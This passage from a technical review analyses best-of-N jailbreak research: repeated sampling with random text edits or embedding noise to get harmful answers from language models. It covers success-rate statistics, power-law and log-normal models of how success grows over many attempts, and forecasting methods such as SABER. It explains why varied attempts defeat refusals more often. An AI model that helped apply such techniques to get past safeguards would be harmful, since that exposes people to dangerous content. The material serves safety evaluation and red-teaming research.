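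The variance of p also explains why 20 attempts with new variants can be much more likely to succeed at least once than 20 attempts with a single variant. In the example, an attempt with a new random variant fails 85% of the time. The probability that all 20 fail is 0.85^20, or about 4%, so at least one succeeds about 96% of the time.

If someone instead picks one variant at random and sends it 20 times, they have a 50% chance of picking one that never works. The variant with p = 0.1 succeeds at least once in 88% of cases, and the variant with p = 0.5 almost always does. The overall chance of at least one success is only (0 + 0 + 0.88 + 1)/4, or about 47%. The average chance of success per attempt is 15% either way, but here all 20 attempts fail if the chosen variant never works.

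Two new variants both fail with a probability of 0.85² = 0.7225, while two samples of one random variant both fail with a probability of 0.765. With two attempts, the difference, here 0.0425, is exactly the variance of p. Biroli proves that, for any number of attempts, new variants do at least as well on average as repeated samples of one random variant.

New variants don't always do better than the clean prompt. If the clean prompt also had a 15% chance per attempt, sending it 20 times would succeed 96% of the time too. When each variant gets only one attempt, new variants do better only if their average p is higher than the clean prompt's chance, regardless of how much p varies around that average.

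Random edits can raise a model's average chance of giving a harmful answer even if they push it towards refusal as often as towards compliance. Suppose a model's first token is either a refusal or the start of a harmful answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 6. At temperature 1, the model answers about 0.25% of the time. If half of the edits widen the gap to 9 and the other half narrow it to 3, the chance of an answer falls to about 0.01% for the first half and rises to about 4.7% for the second. The average is 2.4%, nearly ten times the original chance, because the original chance was already close to zero and could not fall much. Over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one harmful answer rises from 22% without edits to 91% with a new random edit each time.

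This may be why typos can turn about as many refusals into answers as answers into refusals, while repeated random edits greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer.

### Edited and unedited requests on commercial models

Hughes and colleagues tested whether resending alone could explain their results. They sent each of the 159 unedited requests 500 times at temperature 1 and compared the success rates with those for edited requests. The approximate unedited rates below come from their reported ratios of edited to unedited rates.

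| Model | Unedited, 500 attempts | Edited, 500 attempts | Edited, corrected for shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 66% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.5% | 57% | 47% |

(The text of the preprint gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its detailed results give 66% and 57%. The text has probably swapped the two models, and the unedited rates here assume so.)

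The last column uses the same rough correction as the previous section. The unedited runs ended at 500 attempts, so their final rates don't need it.

Even after the correction, edited requests succeeded much more often on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the edits must have raised the average chance of success per attempt for many requests. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where only about 24 requests succeeded with edits, compared with 11 without. At temperature 0, resending unedited requests achieved very little, as expected, because each response nearly repeats the last.

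Some requests succeeded when resent without any edits. Larsen found at least one fully compliant response for 454 prompt-model pairs, about 13% of the total. For 69% of these pairs, the expected number of attempts before the model complied was five or fewer. Some of the pairs probably involved requests that the model usually answers, so these figures don't measure how often repetition defeats a reliable refusal.

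### Best-of-N at temperature 0

Hughes and colleagues also repeated the main experiment at temperature 0. After 10,000 attempts with edited text, the success rate was lower than at temperature 1 on every model, with the drop ranging from 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, a model usually either refuses a given variant every time or answers it every time, so nearly all the variation between attempts comes from the edits. The edits alone therefore got harmful answers to most of the requests that had succeeded at temperature 1, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the rate fell from about 50% to 22%.

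Claude 3 Opus had answered over 90% of the requests by the end of both runs, which left little room for a difference between them. The final results therefore do not show that decoding randomness contributes almost nothing at temperature 1. A comparison after 100 attempts would be more informative.

### How often a successful variant succeeds again

In the third test, mentioned earlier, Hughes and colleagues re-sent successful variants 100 times each. The table shows how often the variants succeeded again on each model.

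| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

These rates average 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. The preprint instead reports averages of 30% at temperature 1 in the text, and 32% and 47% in the caption. The 47% can't be the average of these six models, since only two of them are above it. The abstract of the conference version by Hughes and colleagues doesn't give an average, and the individual rates are safer to rely on.

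A best-of-N variant that succeeds once usually fails the next time, and the team concludes that the method exploits randomness in the system and doesn't find reliably harmful prompts. But a successful variant should be compared with an average variant of the same request. A request that takes 250 attempts to succeed has an average chance of very roughly 0.4% per attempt, so a variant that succeeds again 15% or 46% of the time is far more effective than average.

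The repeat rate can even give an estimate of the variance split. Variants with a high p are more likely to succeed, so they are overrepresented among the successes. If R is the chance that a successful variant succeeds again, then

R = m + (variance of p)/m.

In the four-variant example, R is 0.15 + 0.0425/0.15, or about 43%. If all the variants were equally effective, R would equal m. Rearranging the formula gives the edits' share of the total variance as (R − m)/(1 − m), which is again one third in the example.

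For requests that a model rarely answers, m is close to zero and the share is almost equal to R. Judging by the repeat rates, edits therefore accounted for between 15% and 46% of the variance at temperature 1, depending on the model, and decoding accounted for the rest. The shares for edits are probably a little too high, because each repeat rate averages in some requests that the model answers easily.

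At temperature 0, each variant either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Only about a third succeeded consistently. For most of the others, the model's most likely response was probably a refusal, and the original success was probably due to chance in sampling.

Only 15% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's successful variants worked again at temperature 0, compared with half of Claude 3 Opus's, so Gemini's successes depended more on random sampling. This may explain why temperature mattered so much more for Gemini than for Opus.

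### A grid of variants and responses

Biroli measured both sources of randomness directly by collecting many responses to each of many variants. The main grids, for Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, covered 400 AdvBench requests with 100 variants per request and 300 responses per variant, or 12 million responses per model. The grids for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were smaller, with 100 requests, 40 variants per request and 32 responses per variant.

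Biroli describes the chance that a variant gets a harmful response with a formula borrowed from the physics of particles crossing an energy barrier:

p = e^(−α − η/T).

Here T is the temperature, α depends only on the request, and η depends on the variant. Raising α or η lowers the chance of a harmful response. Since η can't be negative, e^(−α) is the highest chance any variant of the request can have, and most variants are well below it.

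For a typical request at temperature 1, the fitted share of variance from differences between variants is about a third for Llama 3.1 8B, a tenth for each of the two Qwen models and 2% for Gemma 2 9B. But most of the grids used embedding noise, so these shares may not apply to typos. In a smaller grid with typed edits on Qwen 2.5 3B, the share was about 8%, compared with 12% for embedding noise on the same 100 requests.

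The share of variance due to the edits also depends heavily on the judge. The main judge counted 4.4% of Qwen 2.5 3B's responses as harmful. A stricter judge flagged only 0.3% of the same responses, and the share fell below 1%, partly because it shrinks when harmful responses are rare.

A separate run for each of the two Qwen models used 10,000 variants per request, with one response to each. The average success rates per request (on a logarithmic scale) correlated well with those from the grids, at 0.85 and 0.96, so one response per variant is enough to estimate a request's average chance of success.

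### How temperature changes the effect of an edit

Biroli ran part of the Qwen 2.5 3B grid again at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using 100 requests and the same variants as at temperature 1. The values of α and the distribution of η stayed roughly constant, as the formula assumes. This makes it possible to predict the chance at a new temperature T′ from the chance at temperature 1:

p(T′) = e^(−α(1 − 1/T′)) × p(1)^(1/T′).

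The predictions had 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than a simpler rule that divides both α and η by the temperature.

For a typical request on this model, α is about 1.8, so the best possible variant has a 16% chance of success. The formula gives these chances for three variants of such a request:

| Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5% | 5% | 7.4% |
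| 0.015% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Raising the temperature helps the weakest variants most and does not help the best one. The second variant is a hundred times as likely to succeed as the third at temperature 0.5, ten times as likely at 1, and less than five times as likely at 1.5. The result therefore depends more on which edit the model receives when the temperature is lower.

Biroli's experiment adjusting the embedding noise along the probe's direction supports this. An adjustment of one standard deviation, as measured by the probe, multiplied the harmful response rate by about 3.5 at temperature 0.5, 2.5 at temperature 1 and 2.1 at temperature 1.5. Without the adjustment, the rates at those temperatures were 3.1%, 5.6% and 9.8%. With the stricter judge, harmful responses were too rare to show whether temperature changed the effect.

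The formula probably doesn't extend to greedy decoding. It predicts that as the temperature approaches zero, almost every variant's chance of success falls to zero and none can exceed e^(−α), but Hughes and colleagues found many variants that succeeded nearly every time at temperature 0. The formula also implies that harmful responses become more common as the temperature rises, whereas full compliance in Larsen's test of unedited prompts was lowest at temperature 1. So far, the temperature results come from one small model tested between 0.5 and 1.5, with noise added to the embeddings instead of typed edits.

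## Why success over many attempts looks like a power law

The success rates in the best-of-N experiment rose quickly over the first hundred attempts and then more and more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that one short formula describes the curves for most models:

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ a N^(−b).

Here a and b are positive constants that differ between models and between text, images and audio. The negative logarithm of the success rate follows a power law, meaning that it falls in proportion to a fixed power of N. The success rate itself can't rise as a power of N for long, because it would pass 100%.

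For example, a = 5 and b = 0.3 give these values:

| Attempts | −ln(ASR@N) | ASR@N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 2.51 | 8% |
| 100 | 1.26 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 73% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the middle column by 10^(−0.3), or about half. Halving the logarithm is the same as taking the square root of the success rate, so 8% becomes 28% and then 53%. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the middle column forms a straight line with slope −b. The published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow a similar pattern, with the negative logarithm of the success rate falling from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.46 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000.

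When nearly every request has succeeded, −ln(ASR@N) is almost equal to the survival, so the survival also follows a power law. At lower success rates the two differ. At 28% success, the negative logarithm is 1.26 and the survival is 0.72.

### Many exponentials can add up to a power law

The pattern is puzzling because, for a single request where each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. With p = 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law with b = 0.3, it would only halve between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

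Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the 159 requests from the best-of-N experiment. Each request followed its own exponential curve, yet for most models the average across requests followed a power law. They found the same pattern in older data on 128 math problems, where a model succeeds if any of its attempts is correct.

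Success over many attempts looks like a power law because requests differ greatly in difficulty. In a hypothetical test set of 80 requests, 40 have a 10% chance of success per attempt, 20 have 1%, 10 have 0.1% and 10 have 0.01%. The table shows the expected share of each group that the model still refuses.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | All 80 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
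| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 90% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 37% | 4.6% |

Each group's survival soon drops sharply, but a harder group remains at least until the last row. Between 10 and 1,000 attempts, overall survival halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, as it would under a power law with b of about 0.3.

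The general rule uses the density f(p), which describes how the requests in a test are spread over the possible values of p. The overall survival is

S(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). This is nearly 1 when p is far below 1/N and nearly 0 when p is far above it, so the survival after N attempts is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. Now suppose that near zero the density is itself a power law, f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1). Substituting u = Np gives

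S(N) ≈ C N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers other than integers.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result and its converse, which needs mild assumptions about how smooth the density is. So the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density near zero behaves like p^(b−1). When b is below 1, the density rises as p approaches zero, so the test has many very hard requests. When b is 1, the density is level near zero, and when b is above 1, very hard requests are scarce.

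### A worked case

The Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, makes the calculation exact. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the total probability 1. Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent by N, so the survival is

S(N) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)].

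For large N, the ratio Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which leaves

S(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

The exponent b is therefore simply α, and β affects only the constant in front.

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the constant is 0.886, so about 8.9% of requests are still refused after 100 attempts (8.8% by the exact formula) and 0.9% after 10,000. The average chance of success per attempt is one third, but the share of requests with p below x is √x. This means 10% of requests have a chance below 1%, and most of those are still refused after 100 attempts. If every request had a one-third chance, practically none would still be refused by then.

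Real test sets need a slightly different curve, because for most models even the easiest requests have a p far below 1. Schaeffer and colleagues got good fits from a similar distribution with an adjustable maximum, often around 1% or 10%.

### Why Llama 3 8B broke the pattern

Some distributions of p don't produce a power law. If every request has a p of at least some minimum, p_min, greater than zero, the average survival can't exceed (1 − p_min)^N, so it eventually falls exponentially.

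Llama 3 8B seems to be such a case. Its −ln(ASR@N) fell faster than any power law, and Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by the lack of very hard requests. Every request in the test succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so nothing remained to slow the average down. (Hughes and colleagues report 94% for a Llama model of this size. That figure may leave out successes that their human reviewers rejected.)

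### Does a strong attack make the curve exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a similar change in other models under strong attacks. They propose that the survival follows

S(N) ≈ K N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

The constant μ equals −ln(1 − p_min), where p_min is the chance of success per attempt on the hardest requests. If p can get arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the formula is an ordinary power law with exponent ν. Otherwise, the exponential factor dominates after roughly 1/μ attempts. The exponent ν describes how quickly requests become rarer as p approaches p_min.

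When ν is 0.5, requiring the chance of success to be at least 1% lowers survival in the worked case from 8.8% to 3.2% at 100 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the same requirement lowers survival from 2.8% to about 0.0001%.

The experiments covered five open models from the Llama and OLMo families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5. The team collected up to 128 responses to each request, sent either alone or with extra text that an automated search had optimized to defeat refusals. When requests were sent alone, success rose slowly, following a power law. With strong attack text, the curves for models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B bent sharply away from a straight line, while the OpenAI model's curve stayed close to straight.

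The per-request results fit this explanation. When Llama 3.2 3B received the requests alone, most had almost no chance of getting a harmful answer. With the attack text added, even the hardest requests had about a 10% chance.

Halder and colleagues also derive both kinds of curve from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions. In their model, a response is a string of tokens, each +1 or −1, and the prompt determines the energy of every possible string. Strings with low energy are more likely, and they form clusters, one of which counts as unsafe. The probability of the unsafe cluster varies from prompt to prompt, and it is close to zero for enough prompts to produce a power law.

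In the model, attack text acts like a magnetic field that pulls responses towards the unsafe cluster. A weak field raises the exponent of the power law. A strong field pulls in most responses whatever the prompt, so the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Attack strength alone could therefore produce both curves. But this is weak evidence about what happens inside a language model, because anything that keeps p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, above a minimum would also produce the exponential fall.

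The experiments also differ from best-of-N because the attack text was optimized and repeated attempts varied only through decoding randomness, so they don't show that random typos cause a crossover. The curves also cover a short range. The steepest ones flatten at a survival near 0.1%, which the paper attributes to numerical limits in the code. Each of AdvBench's 520 requests is about 0.2% of the set, so the lower end of each curve depends on very few requests.

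### The hardest request in a finite test set

Biroli argues that an exponential crossover can come from the size of the test set. A test with R requests has a survival of

S(N) = (1/R) [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_R)^N].

After enough attempts, only the term for the hardest request matters, and the survival becomes (1 − p_min)^N / R. The survival in any finite test therefore eventually falls exponentially, provided that every request has some chance of success. In the example with 80 requests, it drops from 4.6% at 10,000 attempts to 0.0006% at 100,000 because no request in the set is harder than p = 0.01%.

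To test this, Biroli took random subsets of the 400 AdvBench requests, using the runs with 10,000 variants per request. Each subset followed the same general curve until its hardest request dominated the result, which happened later in larger subsets. If a minimum built into the model had caused the bend, it would have appeared in about the same place for every large subset. The finite test set is therefore a convincing explanation for the bend in these data.

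The position of the bend also depended on the judge. With the main judge, the hardest request for Qwen 2.5 3B began to dominate the curve after about 100 attempts. With a stricter judge, this had not happened by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted curve implied it would happen at about 20,000. For the 20 hardest requests, a manual check of 97 responses flagged only by the main judge found that just two were harmful. The early bend therefore mostly reflects the main judge's mistakes, which gave even the hardest requests a small apparent chance of success.

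Biroli did not run the subset test on the data from Halder and colleagues, so that dispute is still open, and both sides could be partly right. If none of 520 randomly chosen requests has a p below 10%, such requests probably make up less than about 0.6% of all similar requests (by the rule of thumb 3/n). The attack text does seem to have really changed how the model responds, making nearly every request much easier. But a larger set might contain a few very hard requests, and then the exponential fall would stop somewhere below a survival of 0.6%.

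### An exponent that keeps rising

Even before any crossover, the curve may not be a true power law. Biroli measured the local exponent, the steepness of the survival curve at a given number of attempts on logarithmic scales. Under a power law, it would settle at a fixed value. For Qwen 2.5 3B, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

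Those two figures exaggerate the drift. The higher one comes from the range where the hardest request, and the judge's mistakes on it, had begun to dominate. The lower one is low partly because it was measured on the survival instead of −ln(ASR@N). With a = 5 and b = 0.3, the original formula gives a survival exponent that averages 0.07 between 1 and 100 attempts and 0.21 between 100 and 10,000, even though b is constant.

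Qwen 2.5 7B gives cleaner evidence, because no single request made up more than half of its survival at any point up to 5,000 attempts. Its local exponents were:

| Attempts | Main judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

By comparison, the formula from Hughes and colleagues gives exponents between 0.13 and 0.28 over this range when fitted to the first 100 attempts. The rise is therefore real for this model, but smaller than the range of 0.1 to 2 suggests.

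The value of b may drift for the commercial models too. The shuffling of attempts inflated only the earlier published rates, which made the last part of the curve look too flat. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published rates imply that b was 0.29 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and 0.27 between 1,000 and 10,000, but a rough correction changes these to about 0.27 and 0.40. The same correction gives a rise from about 0.35 to 0.58 for GPT-4o and from 0.23 to 0.40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These estimates assume that first successes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, so they suggest a drift but don't establish one.

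### The log-normal alternative

Biroli proposes replacing the Beta distribution with a roughly log-normal one, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. E = −ln p measures how hard a request is, with p averaged over the request's variants. The mean μ_E and standard deviation σ_E of E depend on the model and the type of edit.

This follows approximately from the formula for individual variants in the previous section, p = e^(−α − η/T). Averaging over the variants of a request gives

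E = α + ln(1 + 1/(βT)),

where β now sets how high the barriers η tend to be, with a larger β meaning lower barriers. Biroli found that α and ln β both vary across requests in a bell curve, which makes E close to a bell curve as well.

The Beta and log-normal distributions differ most among the hardest requests. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the log-normal distribution has μ_E = 4.40 and σ_E = 1.76, so a typical request has a 1.2% chance of success per attempt. The share of requests with p below 1/N, which roughly tracks survival after N attempts, is 45% for N = 100, 7.7% for N = 1,000 and 0.3% for N = 10,000. This share falls by a factor of about 6 over the first tenfold increase in N and about 25 over the second, whereas under a power law it would fall by the same factor each time.

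For very large N, the local exponent grows roughly as

(ln N − μ_E) / σ_E².

Because ln N increases slowly, a log-normal curve with a large σ_E can look almost straight over a hundredfold range of attempts. Both distributions may therefore fit the data from a short experiment about equally well.

The log-normal version has some direct support. In statistical tests, the distributions of the fitted α and ln β values were indistinguishable from bell curves, including in the run with typed edits. But that run had only 100 requests, which is few for detecting a difference in the extreme tail. The log-normal curve also predicted success over large numbers of attempts better than the Beta curve did.

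The main weakness is that the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly from embedding noise. The one test of typed edits, on Qwen 2.5 3B, stopped at 100 variants per request. In that test σ_E was 1.25, compared with 0.50 for the main noise setting on the same requests. Biroli's full formula gives a local exponent at 100 attempts of about 0.7 for typed edits and 2.7 for noise. Some of the difference arises because the noise was a stronger attack, but exponents above 2 are still a poor guide to ordinary typos at this scale.

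A fixed exponent is therefore best seen as a convenient summary over a limited range. The evidence against a fixed exponent is fairly strong for the two Qwen models but only suggestive for commercial models. It is less certain that the log-normal curve is the right replacement, because other distributions with few extremely hard requests would also make the exponent rise.

### What the curve reveals about the test set

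In all of these explanations, the shape of the curve depends on how many very hard requests the test contains. In the example with 80 requests, removing the ten hardest would cut survival at 10,000 attempts from 4.6% to less than 0.001%, even though the model would treat the remaining requests exactly as before.

Adding 80 easy requests that the model always answers would instead halve the survival at every N. At high success rates, this halves a and leaves b unchanged, so the curve drops but gets no steeper.

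The mix of topics matters as well. When Biroli repeated the noise test on 200 HarmBench requests, the average of E across the six categories ranged from 2.6 to 3.8 with the main judge. Those averages correspond to typical chances of about 7% and 2% per attempt. (With the stricter labels the differences between categories were not statistically significant.)

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws keep appearing because people who build benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns than to irregular curves. Neither reason has much to do with how a model refuses, and requests from real users might produce quite a different curve.

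Two models can still be compared on the same requests, but the exponent b alone is a poor measure of safety. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the published rates give almost the same b for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.29) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.26), although Claude had answered 41% of the requests after 100 attempts and Gemini only 11%.

The formula also implies that every request eventually succeeds, which no experiment can confirm. A request that fails 10,000 times might have a one-in-100,000 chance per attempt, or no chance at all. If 2% of requests could never succeed, the success rate would level off at 98%. The best-of-N curves for the six commercial models ended between 50% and 95%, too low to show whether that would happen.

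## Predicting large numbers of attempts from small ones

Testing 159 requests with up to 10,000 attempts each can require almost 1.6 million responses, and a judge has to grade every one. An evaluator would rather collect about 100 responses per request and use them to predict the success rate for larger numbers of attempts.

The simplest way to predict the success rate over N attempts is to treat each request's observed success rate as its true per-attempt probability, calculate the chance of at least one success in N attempts, and average over the requests. This usually underestimates the rate, mainly because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

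### Extending a straight line

Hughes and colleagues extrapolated the power law by fitting a straight line to the early values of −ln(ASR@N) on logarithmic scales and extending it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −ln(ASR@N) fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.46 at 1,000. Another fall by the same factor gives 0.24 at 10,000 attempts, or a success rate of 79%, close to the 78% measured in the experiment.

The team fitted the line to all the points up to 1,000 attempts except the first five. The forecasts for 10,000 text attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were accurate for models with lower final rates, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but too low for models with high ones. A curve that steepens as attempts increase would explain the low forecasts. For GPT-4o, the published rates imply an exponent of 0.28 between 50 and 100 attempts and 0.37 between 100 and 1,000, so a line fitted to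 all the early data is too shallow for later attempts.

The test may also have been easier than a real forecast, because the early success rates came from shuffled records that seem to have covered all 10,000 attempts. Those rates probably reflected later successes that an evaluator who stopped at 1,000 attempts wouldn't have seen.

### Estimating the distribution of difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how the per-attempt probability of success is distributed across requests, then use that distribution to calculate the success rate at any N. Evaluators can also use it to predict when a power law won't appear, as with Llama 3 8B.

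With n attempts per request, the evaluator can't measure probabilities below about 1/n, but does know how many requests had no successes. The method looks for a distribution that puts about that share of requests below 1/n. If 40 out of 100 requests never succeed in 100 attempts, the fitted distribution should have about 40% of requests below 1%. (This is a little rough, because a request with p = 1.5% also fails 100 times in a row 22% of the time.)

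The team tested the method on artificial data with a known exponent, b. When they used only part of the data, the method's relative error in estimating b was about a tenth of the straight-line method's. The predicted success rate may change much less than b does. For example, starting from 60% at 100 attempts, exponents of 0.30 and 0.33 give 88% and 89% at 10,000 attempts. The artificial data followed a power law by design, so the test couldn't measure the method's accuracy when the exponent drifts.

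### SABER

Feng and colleagues call their method SABER. It assumes that the per-attempt probabilities follow a Beta distribution, as in the worked case in the previous section. The evaluator sends n attempts at each of K requests and counts the successes, k_i for request i. The method then finds the α and β that make these counts most likely, by maximizing the log-likelihood

ℓ(α, β) = Σ ln B(k_i + α, n − k_i + β) − K ln B(α, β),

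where the sum runs over the K requests.

A request with no successes contributes ln[B(α, n + β)/B(α, β)], the logarithm of the probability that all n attempts fail under the Beta distribution. SABER therefore treats 100 failures as evidence that p is probably small, not that it is zero.

For large N, the survival is close to a constant times N^(−α). Dividing the survival at N by the survival at n removes the constant, which gives the anchored formula:

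ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4. Then (100/1,000)^0.4 is about 0.4, so about 40% of the remaining requests should still not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts. That is 16% of all requests, so the predicted success rate is 84%. The prediction would be 80% with an α of 0.3 and 87% with an α of 0.5.

To test SABER, the team sent 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, for every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. They drew 100 attempts per request at random and predicted the success rate at 1,000. The abstract gives a mean error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simple calculation that takes observed rates at face value. The introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in the detailed results average 1.66, so that is the figure to use. (The 12.04 is not the error of the straight-line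 method.)

SABER was less accurate for random text edits than for the other attacks. Its mean error across these four tests was 2.8 points, compared with 19.0 for the simple calculation.

| Model and judge | Measured at 1,000 | Simple calculation | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, language model judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
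| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language model judge | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |

These results also show that the 92.6% Promptfoo gives for GPT-4.1 mini was measured, not projected. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 tests and too high in two. Forecasting too low is the worse error for a safety evaluation because it makes a model look more robust than it is.

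Evaluators can also turn the formula around to estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a target success rate τ:

N ≈ n [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α).

In the worked case, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts. This estimate is very sensitive to α. It falls to 6,400 if α is 0.5 and rises to about 102,000 if α is 0.3. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows quickly when α is small, but under their formula it grows more slowly. Their three published tests started from 200 attempts and predicted 466, 382 and 197, when the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These numbers are all within 300 of the starting point, so the tests are weak evidence about estimates in the tens of thousands.

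### Rankings that reverse

The same experiments show that a comparison at one attempt can be misleading. On GPT-4.1 mini, random edits did worse at one attempt than ADV-LLM, an attack in which a specially trained model adds text to the request. By 15 attempts, the random edits had overtaken it. The fitted Beta distributions give roughly these success rates:

| Attempts | ADV-LLM | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
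| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |

The ranking reverses because the two attacks differ in how difficulty is distributed across requests. ADV-LLM succeeds easily on some requests and almost never on others, so extra attempts add little, and its fitted α is 0.16. Random edits rarely succeed on the first attempt, but they leave fewer requests with almost no chance of success, and their α is 0.37. An evaluator who tested each attack once would conclude that random edits were the smaller threat, but at 1,000 attempts the measured success rates were 93% for random edits and 75% for ADV-LLM.

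### Forecasts out to 10,000 attempts

Biroli fits the barrier formula p = e^(−α − η/T) to all the requests together. Five numbers describe each combination of model and type of edit: the mean and spread of α across requests, the mean and spread of ln β, and the correlation between α and ln β. (These are not SABER's α and β. Here α measures a request's basic difficulty, and β sets how high the barriers for its variants tend to be.)

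Requests with no successes stay in the fit, where they set a lower limit on difficulty. Leaving them out can badly distort the result. An earlier version of the method fitted each request separately and dropped those with fewer than three successes. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept only 80 of 100 requests and gave a typical chance of success per attempt of about 13%, compared with about 6% when all 100 were in the fit.

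Biroli also compared three methods on the same task, each using data from up to 100 variants per request to predict survival at up to 10,000 attempts. The table shows the typical factor by which each method's forecast was off. A factor of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 2 means the forecast was twice or half the true value.

| Model and judge | Five-parameter fit | Beta fit, as in SABER | Power law |
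|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, main judge | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, stricter judge | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, main judge | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, stricter judge | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The five-parameter fit was the most accurate every time. The Beta fit was clearly more accurate than the power law on the 3B model, but the two were about equally accurate on the 7B model.

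However, the five-parameter fit needed 300 responses to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 responses per request, three times the 10,000 attempts it was predicting. The result is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that 100 responses per request would be enough. The long forecasts also used embedding noise. For typed edits, Biroli checked the fit only within the range of the data, where its predicted success rate was off by 1.7 points on average.

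The four methods can't be ranked by their errors because the tasks and units differ. If a model still refuses 2% of requests and the forecast is 4%, the forecast of the share still refused is off by a factor of two, but the forecast success rate is off by only two percentage points. The errors of SABER (1.66 points) and Hughes and colleagues (4.4 points) are in the same units, but SABER forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 and Hughes and colleagues from 1,000 to 10,000, with different models. Feng and colleagues ran a version of the straight-line method on their own data, and the anchored formula was more accurate in both settings they compared.

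### What breaks a forecast

Some requests may never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. A Beta distribution doesn't allow for such requests, so it predicts that the success rate will eventually reach 100%. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of requests with p = 0, which limits the success rate to 1 − π. In the worked case, if 10% of all requests can never succeed and α stays at 0.4 for the rest, the forecast falls from 84% to 78% for 1,000 attempts and from 94% to 85% for 10,000.

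A small sample isn't enough to determine π, because 100 failures in a row are consistent with any p up to about 3%. Even 10,000 attempts may not be enough. When Biroli counted a response as harmful only if two judges agreed, 43 of 400 requests to Qwen 2.5 7B never succeeded in 10,000 attempts.

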